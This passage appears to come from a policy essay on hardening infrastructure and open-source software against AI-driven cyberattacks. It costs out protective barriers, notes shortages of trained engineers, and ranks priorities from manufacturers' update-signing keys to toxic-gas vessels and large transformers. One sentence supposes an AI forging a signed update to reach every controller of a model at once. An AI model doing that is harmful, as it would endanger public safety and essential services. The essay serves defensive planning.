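Added barriers would probably cost much less than early replacement. Suppose, to invent an example, that a country has 20,000 dangerous sites, and protecting each one costs $250,000 and takes a crew two weeks. The total is $5 billion, a small fraction of what the United States spent on the year-2000 problem, but the work takes 40,000 crew-weeks. A thousand crews could finish in 40 weeks, while a hundred would need almost eight years. Engineers also have to study each site before a crew arrives, so trained people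 are likely to run short before money does. The same is true of open-source software. A group of AI and technology companies pledged $12.5 million in March to help maintainers deal with reports of flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. That is about $2,500 for each flaw Anthropic alone had reported by November.

With so few people, the order of work matters a lot. Manufacturers' update systems should come near the top, because an AI that can sign a false update could reach every controller of a given model at once. A manufacturer can protect its signing keys with offline storage and a two-person rule within weeks, without customers having to replace anything. Remote-access services that many utilities share are similar.

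Among physical sites, those where damage would be deadly or slow to repair should be hardened before those that crews can restart the same day. The first group includes vessels of toxic gas with only computerized safeguards, power stations that restart a grid after a total blackout, and the largest transformers, whose replacements can take two to four years to arrive. A neighborhood substation matters less if someone can drive out and close its breakers.

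Owners can keep most other controllers until they wear out if they start buying better ones now. A controller installed in 2027 with a 20-year life will still be running in 2046, so each year of buying the old kind adds a twentieth of the equipment to what owners will later have to protect or replace early.
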